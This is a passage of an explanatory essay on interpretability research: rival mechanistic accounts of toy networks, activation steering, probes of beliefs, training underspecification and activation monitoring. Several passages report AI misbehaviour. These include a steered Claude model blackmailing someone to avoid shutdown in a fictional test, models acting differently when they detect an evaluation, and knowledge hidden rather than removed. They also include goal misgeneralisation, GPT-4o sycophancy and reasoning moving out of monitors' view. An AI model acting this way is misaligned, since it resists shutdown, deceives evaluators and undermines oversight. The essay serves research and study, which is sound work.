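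These counts make the disagreement look larger than it is. Méloux and colleagues count the same algorithm placed in different units as two explanations, and a task with four inputs provides very few chances to rule out wrong explanations. Fewer explanations remained when the task combined several gates, which suggests that richer tasks may help. But more than one algorithm passed a strict causal test in a network where the researchers could check everything. They reasonably ask anyone who thinks the problem goes away in large language models to show why.

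### Clocks and pizzas

Nobody would argue for long over a six-unit XOR network. The best-known dispute about a real mechanism concerns modular addition, the arithmetic of clock faces, in which 10 + 3 = 1 on a twelve-hour dial. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a small transformer that had learned it. The network placed each number at an angle on a circle, like the hours on a dial. If the dial has p numbers, then a sits at the point (cos wa, sin wa), where w = 2πk/p for some whole number k. Nanda and colleagues concluded that the network added the two angles by multiplying coordinates:

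cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

It then gave each possible answer c a score of cos w(a + b − c), which is highest when c is the right answer.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named this algorithm the clock and reported that similar networks used a different one. They trained transformers on a dial of 59 numbers. One had ordinary attention, and in the other every position attended equally to every other, which took away an easy way of multiplying. Both placed the numbers on circles and both learned the task. In the network without ordinary attention, they argued, the two points are averaged rather than multiplied. The midpoint is

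cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

For a given sum, all the midpoints lie on one line through the centre of the circle, so the network can find the answer by working out which slice of the disc the midpoint is in. They called this the pizza algorithm. Its score for an answer c is

|cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos w(a + b − c)

The extra factor depends on how far apart the two numbers are. If they are on opposite sides of the dial, the midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. For example, on a twelve-hour dial, 1 + 7 and 2 + 8 have different answers but the same midpoint. A network can resolve this ambiguity by using several circles with different values of k, since numbers that are opposite on one circle needn't be opposite on another.

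This gave Zhong and colleagues several ways to tell the algorithms apart. They measured how much the score for the right answer varied among pairs of numbers the same distance apart, as a fraction of how much it varied overall. This fraction is near 0 if the distance determines the score and near 1 if distance is irrelevant. It was 0.17 for the supposed pizza network and 0.85 for the supposed clock. They also restricted the pizza network to one circle at a time. The pizza formula then explained about 99% of the variance in its output scores, and the clock formula about 75%. When they gradually increased the strength of attention, the networks switched from pizza to clock, and wider networks needed stronger attention to switch.

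In 2025 a group centred on McGill University disputed this in two papers. McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, treated the clock and the pizza as two implementations of one algorithm. They compared that algorithm to the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, a number below 91 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 can only be 10. In their account, each group of units narrows the answer to a rough set of candidates, and the right answer is the one that all the sets share.

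Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, went further and argued that the clock "does not occur naturally in practice". Their argument begins with the input to a typical unit in the first layer after attention, which is close to cos(wa + φ) + cos(wb + φ), where φ is a phase that differs between units. A standard identity turns this into

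(cos wa + cos wb) cos φ − (sin wa + sin wb) sin φ

The two sums in brackets are twice the coordinates of the midpoint. So these units get all their information about a and b from the midpoint, as in the pizza algorithm and not the clock algorithm. If a unit's phases for a and b were unrelated, the layer would keep both angles and its activity would form a torus, a doughnut-shaped surface, which would not match the clock algorithm either.

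They then downloaded the clock network that Zhong's team had published. For one group of units with the same k, two dimensions captured more than 99% of the variance in their inputs, and the points formed the same disc as in the pizza network. In hundreds of networks they trained themselves, the inputs that units responded to most strongly had almost the same distribution whether or not the network used ordinary attention.

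This is strong evidence that the two networks are more alike than the 2023 account suggested, particularly because it includes the original clock network. But it doesn't show that they are the same throughout, because the 2023 measurements still differ between them, and networks that share a shape in one layer can still differ elsewhere.

Researchers haven't settled the matter. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (2026) still describes the clock and the pizza as qualitatively different mechanisms. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (November 2026) still uses the distance test and reports scores between 0.976 and 0.990 for all its networks, well on the clock side. But a network that keeps both angles, as in the torus case, would also have outputs that hardly depend on distance, so a high score is better evidence against the pizza than for the clock.

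The same paper also shows that a formula can fit well even when it describes the wrong mechanism. Its researchers made up a set of pure pizza scores and found that clock-like terms explained 81% of the variance. Pizza-like terms also explained 81% of the variance in pure clock scores. The 75% that Zhong's team reported for the clock formula is therefore about what one might expect if that formula were wrong.

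### Two accounts of the same permutation networks

A related dispute has come closer to being resolved. A permutation is a way of rearranging a list, and doing one permutation after another gives a third. Small networks can learn to predict the third from the first two. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the networks represent each permutation as a matrix and multiply the matrices. They inspected the weights and outputs and used ablations to confirm this account.

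Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, recreated the setup for permutations of five and six items and came to a different conclusion. They found that a typical unit deals with one set of permutations, called a coset, such as all those that put item 5 in position 1. Each of the two permutations being combined contributes a value to the unit, such as 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4. The two values cancel if and only if the combined permutation is in the set. So if the unit switches on, the combined permutation is not in the set, and enough such units can rule out every answer but one. The team's causal experiments seemed to support this account.

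*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) confirmed that the units had the properties reported by both Chughtai's and Stander's teams, but argued that neither team had explained how the units work together. In its account, each matrix moves points around in space, and the network has learned a small set of points that the matrices only shuffle among themselves. For permutations of five items, one such set has five evenly spaced points in four dimensions. The weights follow the matrices, as Chughtai's team saw. They are also constant on cosets, as Stander's team saw, because all the permutations in a coset send a given point to the same place.

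The new account explains why networks learn one four-dimensional family of matrices much more often than another of the same dimension, which had been puzzling. The more common family needs a set of five points, and so at least 5² = 25 units, while the other needs ten points and at least 100 units.

Wu and colleagues also used an unusually hard test. They reasoned that a correct explanation should allow someone to prove that the network is accurate without trying every input. They wrote programs that used each explanation to calculate a guaranteed minimum accuracy, and ran them on 100 networks. The coset explanation gave a minimum of 0% for every network. Their own explanation gave a minimum of at least 95% for 45 of the networks, in about a third of the time it took to try every input. For roughly half of the networks, it gave no guarantee. When they examined these failures, they found that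 many of the networks differed from their explanation, for example because they lacked some of the units it requires.

A guarantee of 0% doesn't refute the coset explanation, since Wu's team may have been too pessimistic in turning it into a proof. Another of their results is more worrying for anyone who relies on interventions. They repeated the causal experiments of Stander and colleagues on a network where they knew the coset explanation could not be right, and the results pointed in the same direction. The original experiments therefore gave the explanation little support, even though they could have refuted it.

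### Fifty versions of a fly's visual system

So far the rival explanations have come from different researchers or different designs. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) showed that they can also come from training one design many times and from changing the intervention. It studied flyvis, a model of part of a fruit fly's visual system. The model's builders took the wiring between 64 cell types from an anatomical map, trained the remaining 734 parameters to estimate motion in video, and released 50 trained versions.

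Dhawan silenced the output of the T4 and T5 cells, which respond to motion in particular directions. Afterward, 40 versions of the model reproduced their normal response on at most two of eight test clips, eight versions did so on three or four, and two did so on six. The intervention also cut off eight of the 34 cell types that feed the model's output stage, so it can't show how much the rest of the network depends on T4 and T5.

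Another experiment avoided the output stage. Starting with 21 cell types switched on, a search program added others until T4 and T5 had roughly their usual preferences for direction. It succeeded within 15 additions in 25 versions, exactly half of the total. The cell type Mi1 was in all 25 successful sets and TmY15 was in 23, but the other members varied. Someone who studied only one version could have reported a circuit that is missing from many of the others, though a step-by-step search like this can also miss circuits that exist.

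Even within one version, the choice of intervention affected which connections had the largest effects. To remove a connection, an experimenter has to choose what replaces its signal. Dhawan tried zero, the connection's average signal on other clips, and its signal during a different behaviour. On average, only five to seven connections were among the 20 with the largest effects under all three choices.

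One replacement was misleading. When each removed connection kept its average signal from the same clip, the search found circuits with a median of 4.5 connections that seemed to reproduce the behaviour in 16 of 20 cases. Only three of those circuits contained any path from the light-sensing cells to the output stage. The others couldn't have been responding to the clip, and seemed to work only because the replacement signals already carried information about it.

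### What to do when several explanations pass

One response is to set stricter requirements for an explanation. Méloux and colleagues found that choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out one explanation in their networks, and they doubt that one extra unit is a good reason to reject an explanation. They see more promise in requiring an explanation to cover the whole network and give a causal justification for whatever it leaves out. The accuracy proofs for permutation networks are a demanding version of this, but they rely on an exact definition of the right answer for every input, which nobody has for a chatbot.

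Studying several seeds takes more computing time but no new theory, though researchers must decide what counts as finding the same mechanism twice. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, suggests comparing what a part does, where it is, when it appears in training, how it interacts with other parts, and which region of weight space it occupies. He examined attention heads that attend to the previous token in four sizes of Pythia, with nine seeds of each size. These heads appeared after roughly a thousand training steps in all four sizes, but their positions varied considerably more than the timing did. A claim that Pythia models develop these heads would therefore generalise better than a claim about which layer they are in.

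Researchers can also make their claims more abstract, as McCracken and colleagues did for modular addition. Some details clearly don't belong in a general explanation, such as which frequencies (values of k) a network uses, since its random starting weights determine them, according to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026). But an abstract claim can be harder to refute because it predicts less. When Zhong and colleagues restricted their two networks to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to zero for pairs of numbers certain distances apart, while the clock network had no such weakness. A description that covers both networks can't predict that difference.

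The last option is to accept several explanations. The Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics make identical predictions, and physicists use both. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network partly as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other goal. By that standard, two explanations can both be good enough.

Whether an explanation is good enough depends on the goal. An engineer who wants a model to mention goblins less often can use any explanation that identifies an effective place to intervene. Someone who needs to know that the habit is gone needs more than that, because if two circuits can each produce it, disabling one may leave the other intact.

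## Does knowing a mechanism tell us how the model will behave?

A model's complete weights determine how it responds to every possible prompt. Anyone who has them can run the model on a given prompt and observe the response, but this is a behavioural test, and they can try only a limited number of prompts. Predicting behaviour from a mechanism requires working out the response from an account of the model's computation, and existing accounts of language models cover only small parts of that computation.

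The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that studies AI safety, has tried to get predictions directly from the weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* (2026) estimates a network's average output on random inputs. A tester would run the network many times and average the outputs. An error of about ε requires about 1/ε² runs, and each run through layers of n units takes about n² multiplications, so the total is about n²/ε² multiplications. ARC's method approximates the distribution of activations in each layer from the distribution in the layer before, without running the network. This takes about n/ε² multiplications.

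For networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, this method sometimes matched the accuracy of sampling with less than a hundredth of the computation. It could also estimate the probability of events too rare for a similar amount of testing to detect. But these networks had random weights, and nobody can yet do the same for a trained chatbot. The method starts by assuming that activations roughly follow a bell curve, and training can make them depart from it in important ways. ARC has also reported that the method breaks down as networks get deeper.

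### What a partial account leaves out

Suppose that researchers study a goblin-prone model on English chat prompts. They find a circuit that adds 3 points to the score for "goblin" whenever the tone is whimsical, and the model mentions goblins if the total score is above 2. Even if they are right about the circuit, their predictions could fail in three ways:

| Prompt | Score predicted from the circuit | Actual score | Reason for the difference |
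|---|---|---|---|
| Whimsical chat in English | 3 (goblins) | 3 (goblins) | No difference |
| Sober question about folklore | 0 (no goblins) | 3 (goblins) | A second circuit responds to the topic |
| Whimsical chat in Finnish | 3 (goblins) | 0 (no goblins) | The circuit works only in English |
| Whimsical comment in computer code | 3 (goblins) | 1 (no goblins) | Another component subtracts 2 when the circuit is active in code |

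The share of a behaviour that a single route through the model explains can differ even between very similar tasks. Shih, Winnicki and Darve (*When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, 2026) fine-tuned a language model to follow a sequence of moves and write down the state after each one. Part of the state was a hidden bit that depended on the order of the moves. When they changed the model's internal record of this bit but not the written text, the model usually continued from the changed record. They then looked for how the record affected the next state. Under one set of rules, cutting a single attention connection removed 94% of the effect. Under a second set, which differed only in how moves changed the hidden bit, no single component accounted for more than 24%, and cutting four connections together removed 69%.

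Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), a collection of preliminary results, has a good example of interactions. When researchers asked a model for the colour of grass, two features that both seemed to represent green became active. Suppressing one changed the answer to "red", but suppressing the other had no effect. The second feature was mostly connected to later features for the hexadecimal codes that software uses for colours. When they asked for the code for green instead, suppressing this feature changed the answer from 00FF00 to 0000FF, the code for blue.

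They then tested whether knowing a feature's later connections helps predict its effect. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked similar-looking features by how likely each was to change an answer. A perfect ranking scores 0, and guessing would average 0.5. Opus 4.7 scored 0.446 when it saw only the usual descriptions of the features and 0.355 when it also saw their connections. The connections helped, but the predictions were still poor.

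Knowing a mechanism can help predict how a model will behave on inputs outside the range that researchers have studied. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used known mechanisms to predict whether a model's answers were correct. In one task, the model had to say whether an item's price lay between two limits, and earlier research had identified the comparisons it makes. For each new question, Huang and colleagues copied the activations that store these comparisons into runs on questions the model had already answered correctly. If this reliably made the model give its answer to the new question in those runs, the model was probably still using the mechanism, and that answer was probably right.

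On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, this check scored 0.907 on familiar questions and 0.856 after the currency format changed. A probe trained to recognise correct answers from the end of the prompt scored 0.955 on the familiar questions but only 0.627 after the change. Checking the mechanism was the best method in eight of ten tests on altered inputs.

The check did less well when researchers knew only a fragment of the mechanism. On familiar exam questions from many subjects, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's own confidence. Huang and colleagues also found parts of early layers that strongly affected the answer but hardly helped predict whether it was right, probably because the model computes them correctly whether or not its final answer is right. The check also needs activations from each new question, so it can flag a likely mistake when the model answers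 but can't identify in advance which questions will cause mistakes.

### What steering does and doesn't show

If steering a model along a direction makes its answers whimsical, that shows the direction can produce whimsy. It doesn't show that the direction is the usual cause, because the model's whimsical answers may normally come from a different mechanism.

Shih and colleagues tested this with function vectors, a common kind of steering vector. To make one, researchers give a model prompts with worked examples of a task, such as translating English words into Spanish. They average the outputs of the attention heads that help most with the task, and add the result to the model's activations on other prompts. Shih and colleagues added the vector on prompts with shuffled examples, where "dog" might be paired with "gato", and measured how far it moved the model towards the right answer. For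 comparison, they copied the final token's activations from a correct prompt at the chosen layer and every later layer, and counted the resulting improvement as 100%.

| Intervention at one layer | Qwen, present to past tense | Llama, English to Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the activation from the correct prompt | 1% | −2% |
| Add the function vector, scaled to the natural difference between the prompts | 1% | 2% |
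| Add the function vector at its working strength | 54% | 82% |
| Add other directions of the same length | 18% to 67% | −32% to 8% |

At the strengths where steering worked, the vectors were 77 and 26 times as long as the typical natural difference, so steering didn't work by recreating the activation that the model has at that layer when it does the task normally. In Qwen, three other directions, all derived from related prompts or tasks, worked at least as well as the function vector, so the choice of direction mattered less than the function vector's success suggested. In Llama, only the function vector had a large effect. Shih and colleagues tested one task and one layer in each model, both chosen because steering worked well there, so their results don't show how often this happens.

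Their experiment with the hidden bit gives much stronger evidence about a mechanism. After they changed the internal record, the model moved to the state that the rules required for the new record 80% of the time under one set of rules and 91% under the other. Comparable changes in random directions had this effect about 2% of the time. When they also changed the next move, the result changed to match, which wouldn't have happened if the vector they used merely pushed the model towards a particular answer.

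Most behaviours have no exact rules to check against, but other tests can show whether a direction contributes to a behaviour in normal use. An experimenter can check that the direction is active, at a similar strength, when the behaviour occurs without steering. She can also remove the direction to see whether the behaviour becomes less common, and compare the effects of adding and removing it with those of doing the same to random directions of equal size. These tests need varied prompts, because the hexadecimal feature was active when the model named the colour of grass but affected the answer only when someone asked for a code. If removal has no effect, another component may have compensated.

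Anthropic's researchers also amplified several features related to desperation in Claude Haiku 4.5, using a fictional scenario in which the model could blackmail someone to avoid a shutdown. The model normally refuses, but amplifying one of the features made it blackmail the person. That makes the feature sensible to monitor, but it doesn't show that the feature would be responsible if the model resorted to blackmail without steering. The same caution applies to "persona" directions that make a model broadly harmful.

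A direction that separates examples with a behaviour from examples without it may not produce that behaviour. The standard way to compute a steering vector is to subtract the average activation on examples without the behaviour from the average on examples with it. *The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (2026) found that on three of four tasks, the resulting vector pushed the model towards the opposite behaviour at most layers. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found no meaningful relationship across 50 behaviours between how far apart the two averages were and how well steering worked.

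### Beliefs and intentions

Some researchers describe what they find inside a model as a belief or an intention. In *Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior*, Friedman and Duede (2026) argue that measurements of a model's internals can't support such descriptions unless researchers also test its behaviour across many contexts.

The usual evidence that a model has beliefs is a probe that separates its activations on true sentences, such as "China is bigger than the Vatican", from its activations on false ones. But people can treat a claim as true without believing it, which philosophers call acceptance. A lawyer may accept her client's innocence in this way during a trial. Beliefs respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance depends on what is at stake. Current probes could succeed whether the model believes the true sentences or only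 accepts them, so Friedman and Duede suggest varying the evidence and the stakes to see what changes.

In Friedman and Duede's example about intention, researchers found that a Claude model could settle on "hat" as the last word of a couplet while the alternative "cat" still influenced the words leading up to it. The philosopher Iwan Williams took this as evidence that the model lacked the commitment that human intentions involve. Friedman and Duede reply that people often keep a plan B open and let it affect how they carry out plan A, so the same measurement fits both interpretations.

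They also draw on a 2017 article by the neuroscientist John Krakauer and colleagues about research on weakly electric fish. Scientists had studied how these fish respond to electrical signals that cover the whole body. After watching the fish hunt, they realised that prey produce signals that cover only a small area. When they applied these smaller signals, they discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) likewise argue that a part's role depends on what it contributes to the behaviour of the larger system.

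These arguments make a good case for varying the context, but researchers can measure more than outputs when they do. Suppose a model endorses a claim when little is at stake but not when the stakes are high. This looks like acceptance, but the model might still represent the claim as true and have become more cautious about saying so. Outputs alone couldn't distinguish these explanations, but if a well-tested probe gave the same reading in both contexts, that would support the second explanation.

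The best reply to Friedman and Duede is that developers can train a model to behave correctly while its internals remain different from what the behaviour suggests. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied models that other researchers had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. The models did worse on questions about it, as intended, but most of the training methods seemed to have hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

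A model may also behave well because it has detected a test. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a model to describe activations in words and a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. When they used this tool to audit Claude Opus 4.6, some descriptions indicated that the model was treating the situation as a test, although its output didn't mention this. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) also discusses test awareness as an issue for the company's evaluations.

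Friedman and Duede recommend severe tests, which a model would almost certainly fail if the hypothesis were false. A test isn't severe if the model might pass anyway because developers trained it to pass or because it behaves differently when it detects a test. Someone who saw only the model's answers might not know that the test wasn't severe, which is a serious problem for behavioural testing. Friedman and Duede acknowledge that models may behave strategically when observed, and that good behaviour in one context may not carry over to another.

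But the reply doesn't show that internal measurements are enough on their own. Saying that a model has hidden knowledge is partly a claim about behaviour, because it implies that the model could still use that knowledge under other conditions. Training rewards the descriptions of activations for allowing accurate reconstruction, not for being true, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their findings with other methods, including varying the prompts. In both cases, the internal evidence gave researchers a reason to doubt what the behaviour seemed to show and suggested what to test next.

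### From full explanation to monitoring

In 2025, OpenAI's GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, points out that people noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and that OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody identified a circuit behind it. Potts, who works on interpretability, would rely mainly on behavioural tests for now, but would invest in studying internals for when those tests begin to fail.

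Anthropic's interpretability team thinks this is becoming urgent. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so people who read that reasoning may miss more. For years, the team's main goal was to explain networks fully by breaking them into understandable parts and describing how the parts interact. This has proved difficult, and the team now favours work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

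Cammarata is more optimistic about full explanation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026), he argues that researchers can now understand most individual neurons, even in models with trillions of weights, though he calls this a working hypothesis. If he is right, researchers would have a much better starting point, but they would still have to work out how the neurons interact on inputs nobody has studied.

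Anthropic already monitors deployed models using tools that translate activations into text. A monitor has to detect signs of trouble without fully explaining the model, but it must do this even on unfamiliar inputs. The price probe failed on such inputs when only the currency format changed. According to Lindsey, the concern that models will put less of their thinking into words makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that read activations.

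## Does the way a model was trained determine what it learned?

OpenAI could inspect the training records of its goblin models without studying their internals. A developer in that position may hope to work out from the training what a model has learned. A complete training history does determine the final weights, since two runs that start from the same weights and process the same data in the same order with the same arithmetic end with the same weights. But people almost always reason from a short description of the training, such as "trained to predict the next word" or "rewarded for helpfulness". A huge number of histories fit a description like that, and they may not all lead to the same model.

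### A model with two weights

Suppose a model takes two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂. In its training data, the inputs are either both 1 or both 0, and the correct output is the same number. The error depends only on w₁ + w₂, so each update changes both weights by the same amount. Training brings the sum of the weights to 1 but never changes their difference.

| | Starting weights | Final weights | Output for 1, 1 | Output for 1, 0 |
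|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run A | 0.3, −0.1 | 0.7, 0.3 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Run B | −0.4, 0.2 | 0.2, 0.8 | 1 | 0.2 |

Both runs fit the training data perfectly. If an output above one half means "yes", they give opposite answers when only x₁ is 1, solely because they started from different random weights. Researchers call it underspecification when the training data don't single out one solution. They usually credit the term to a 2022 paper by D'Amour and colleagues.

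### Runs that differ only in seed

Large networks can differ in the same way. In 2019 McCoy, Min and Linzen reported that copies of the language model BERT varied widely in how they generalised, even though their test scores were similar. D'Amour and colleagues found similar differences on stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose weaknesses that ordinary tests miss.

More recent work has trained models from enough random seeds to show that the results can fall into separate clusters. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to turn statements into questions, such as "My unicorn does move" into "Does my unicorn move?" Two rules fit every question in the training data. One moves the main auxiliary verb, as English grammar requires, and the other moves whichever auxiliary comes first. They produce different questions from a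 sentence like "My unicorn that can sing does move", which the second rule turns into "Can my unicorn that sing does move?" On a test of such sentences, a model scores 100% if it follows the grammatical rule and 0% if it follows the other.

The training data also included sentences whose structure favoured one rule or the other. When 90% of these favoured the grammatical rule, most of the 80 six-layer models scored 100%, but some scored 0%. Three-layer models mostly scored around 70%, which suggests that they followed neither rule consistently. Even when all of these sentences favoured the grammatical rule, models trained from some seeds still learned the other rule, so the data affected which rule a model was likely to learn but didn't determine it.

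Zhao and colleagues found a similar split in Qwen2.5-0.5B. They replaced the trained model's last attention layer and output layer with random weights, using 80 seeds, and trained it further on news articles mixed with questions from a multiple-choice exam. When exam questions made up 10% of the data, one group of models scored near zero because they didn't answer in the required format. The other group scored at least 25%, the score expected from guessing. The 80 models' training losses formed a single smooth peak, so a developer couldn't have detected the split from the loss alone. Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that clusters like these can have different internal mechanisms.

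Such differences between training runs are easy to miss. If one run in ten learns the wrong rule, a developer who trains five models has a 59% chance of never seeing it. Developers rarely train their largest models more than once.

But much of what models learn hardly depends on the seed. *PolyPythias* (2025), a study of fifty pretraining runs, found that performance on standard tasks was largely stable across seeds. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compared four small models and found that their large-scale internal structure was strikingly similar, with some smaller differences that it couldn't explain.

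*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measured how much models trained with different seeds disagreed about the next token's probability. The models came to agree early in training, then diverged sharply, then slowly moved closer again. Larger models regained agreement faster, while smaller ones never fully recovered it. Agreement was more reliable for frequent words and function words, such as "the", than for rare words and content words. A natural explanation is that the seed matters most where the training data provide the least evidence, as in the two-weight model, where the data provided no evidence about inputs that differ.

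### Learning a different goal from the one rewarded

In 2022 Langosco and colleagues described an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin in a video game. During training, the coin was at the right-hand end of the level. The agent learned to run to the right, and kept doing so when the coin was elsewhere. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but pursues something other than what its developers rewarded. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) compares it to a pneumonia classifier that had learned to recognise which hospital took an X-ray.

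Every reward the agent received for a coin also rewarded running right. Someone who knew only that it was rewarded for coins would have wrongly expected it to look for coins. This is the two-weight problem again, with the coin as x₁ and the end of the level as x₂, though chance may not have decided the outcome here, because running right may be easier to learn than recognising a coin. Developers could separate the two by moving the coin around during training, but only if they thought of the distinction in advance.

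Some researchers would object to saying that the agent has a goal. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. The prediction doesn't require settling this, only knowing whether the agent's movements follow the coin or the level.

### Equal performance, different computations

In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) argue from cases like these that training data shape the structures that form inside a model, and that those structures determine what it does in new situations. Most methods for making a model behave as intended work by changing its training data. But two networks can do equally well in training while computing their outputs in essentially different ways, and so behave differently elsewhere. The paper concludes that ordinary testing can't show that a widely deployed system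 is safe, and that developers need a theory of how data shape internal structure.

If two networks give different answers to the same input, their computations must differ somewhere, but the difference may be small. Runs A and B use the same formula with different numbers, whereas the question-forming models seem to have learned two different rules. We can't tell which kind of difference we have from different behaviour on new inputs alone.

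They also argue that training may prefer a solution that does worse on the training data, if it is simpler. This comes from singular learning theory, a mathematical account of learning developed by Sumio Watanabe. Suppose that an ideal Bayesian learner has seen n examples and is comparing a simple solution u with a complex solution v. Leaving out smaller terms, the logarithm of the odds in favour of u is

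n × (ℓ(v) − ℓ(u)) + (λ(v) − λ(u)) × log n

Here ℓ is a solution's average loss, and λ measures its complexity. Suppose the simple solution's loss is 0.01 higher and its complexity is 10 lower. With 1,000 examples, the formula gives −10 + 69 = 59, which overwhelmingly favours the simple solution. With 10,000, it gives −100 + 92 = −8, which favours the complex one. The preference reverses at about 9,100 examples because the penalty for the simple solution's higher loss grows faster than the advantage of its simplicity.

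If the simple solution is the one the developers didn't want, data that favour the intended solution may not be enough to produce it. But the theorem is about Bayesian learners, and real training adjusts weights step by step. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues acknowledge this, and rely on the hypothesis that the solutions training favours change over a run much as the solutions a Bayesian learner favours change with more data. They cite experiments in which the theory was a useful guide to how structure develops in networks. This gives a reason to think that training can go wrong in this way, but doesn't show that it does. Their argument about equal performance doesn't depend on the theorem.

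### "It only predicts text"

A simple and accurate description of what a system does doesn't show that it can't also be doing something more complicated. People often argue that a language model can't understand anything because it only learned to predict the next word. Millière and Buckner call this kind of inference the redescription fallacy. For example, a model that reliably predicts the next token after "48,213 + 7,906 =" and other sums it has never seen has to do some form of addition.

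*Provable Long-Range Benefits of Next-Token Prediction* (2025) gives a mathematical version of this point. It proves that minimising next-token loss leads to a model whose text no test with limited computing power can reliably distinguish from real text, even over long stretches. That is a very demanding standard to reach by training the model to predict only one token at a time. The theorem is about what minimising the loss achieves, and a particular training run may fall short of that.

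*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) argues that we can infer little from a model's training objective about how the model meets it. The paper is responding to the view that language models do little more than count how often words follow one another, which would make them a more flexible version of Block's list of conversations. One of its examples is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, unlike anything in a table of word sequences, that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge whether the input is a photograph or a description in any of several languages.

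The sceptic's best reply is to drop the claim that such a model can't understand and argue instead that we have no good reason to think it does. Shallow methods can predict a great deal of text, and researchers have found language models reciting their training data, using word-sequence statistics and relying on superficial correlations. Finding features in a model doesn't show that it understands either, because anything that compresses text efficiently will contain variables that correlate with what the text is about, and a variable can correlate with the bridge without being a concept of it. Beckmann and Queloz answer that the bridge feature also affects what the model does. When researchers amplified it to ten times its normal maximum, the model claimed to be the bridge.

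This argument is much better than the original, but it no longer relies on the training objective. Both sides now argue about what researchers found inside the models. Beckmann and Queloz think that shallow and sophisticated mechanisms exist side by side in the same model, in which case the sceptic may be right about one task and wrong about another.

More flattering conclusions can involve the same mistake. Someone who says a model is trying to help people because developers rewarded it for helpfulness is also inferring the model's mechanism from its training objective.

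### Predictions from next-word training

A training objective can be a good guide to a model's behaviour even if it is a poor guide to the mechanism. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) take their approach from biology. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds each year and have to find them months later, so one would expect them to have better spatial memories than scrub jays, which depend much less on stored seeds. Experiments have confirmed this. McCoy and colleagues asked what one would similarly expect of a system that developed by predicting internet text.

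They predicted that language models would do worse on rare tasks than on common tasks of equal complexity. They also predicted that models would do worse when the right answer is an improbable piece of text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task. The reason is Bayes' rule:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

If a model decoded ciphers perfectly, the first factor on the right would be zero for every answer but the correct one, and the second factor wouldn't matter. If it decodes imperfectly, the first factor is above zero for some wrong answers too, so the second factor can affect which answer the model gives. Suppose the first factor is 0.9 for the correct but odd sentence and 0.01 for a wrong but ordinary one, and the ordinary sentence is 1,000 times as common. The product of the two factors is then about 11 times as large for the ordinary sentence, so the model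 gives the wrong answer. McCoy and colleagues claim only that language models should behave as if they calculated these factors, not that they actually do.

Their tests of GPT-4 supported both predictions. It decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the answer was a probable sentence, and 13% of the time when the answer was an improbable sequence of words. When it reversed a list of words, it was correct 97% of the time for probable answers and 53% for improbable ones. It also did much better on a cipher that shifts letters by 13 places, which people use online to hide spoilers, than on equally simple ciphers that people rarely use. With a 12-place shift, for example, it decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet."

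A year later, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, repeated some of the tests on OpenAI's o1, which had also been trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering. Its accuracy on ciphers still ranged from 47% for the least probable answers to 92% for the most probable. The difference between common and rare tasks had mostly disappeared, but it returned when the tasks were harder. For example, o1 was better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse when they all began with the letter *i*. It was almost perfect at forming acronyms from either the first or the second letters of words, but it used far more tokens for the second letters. These results are roughly what one would expect from a model with both kinds of training.

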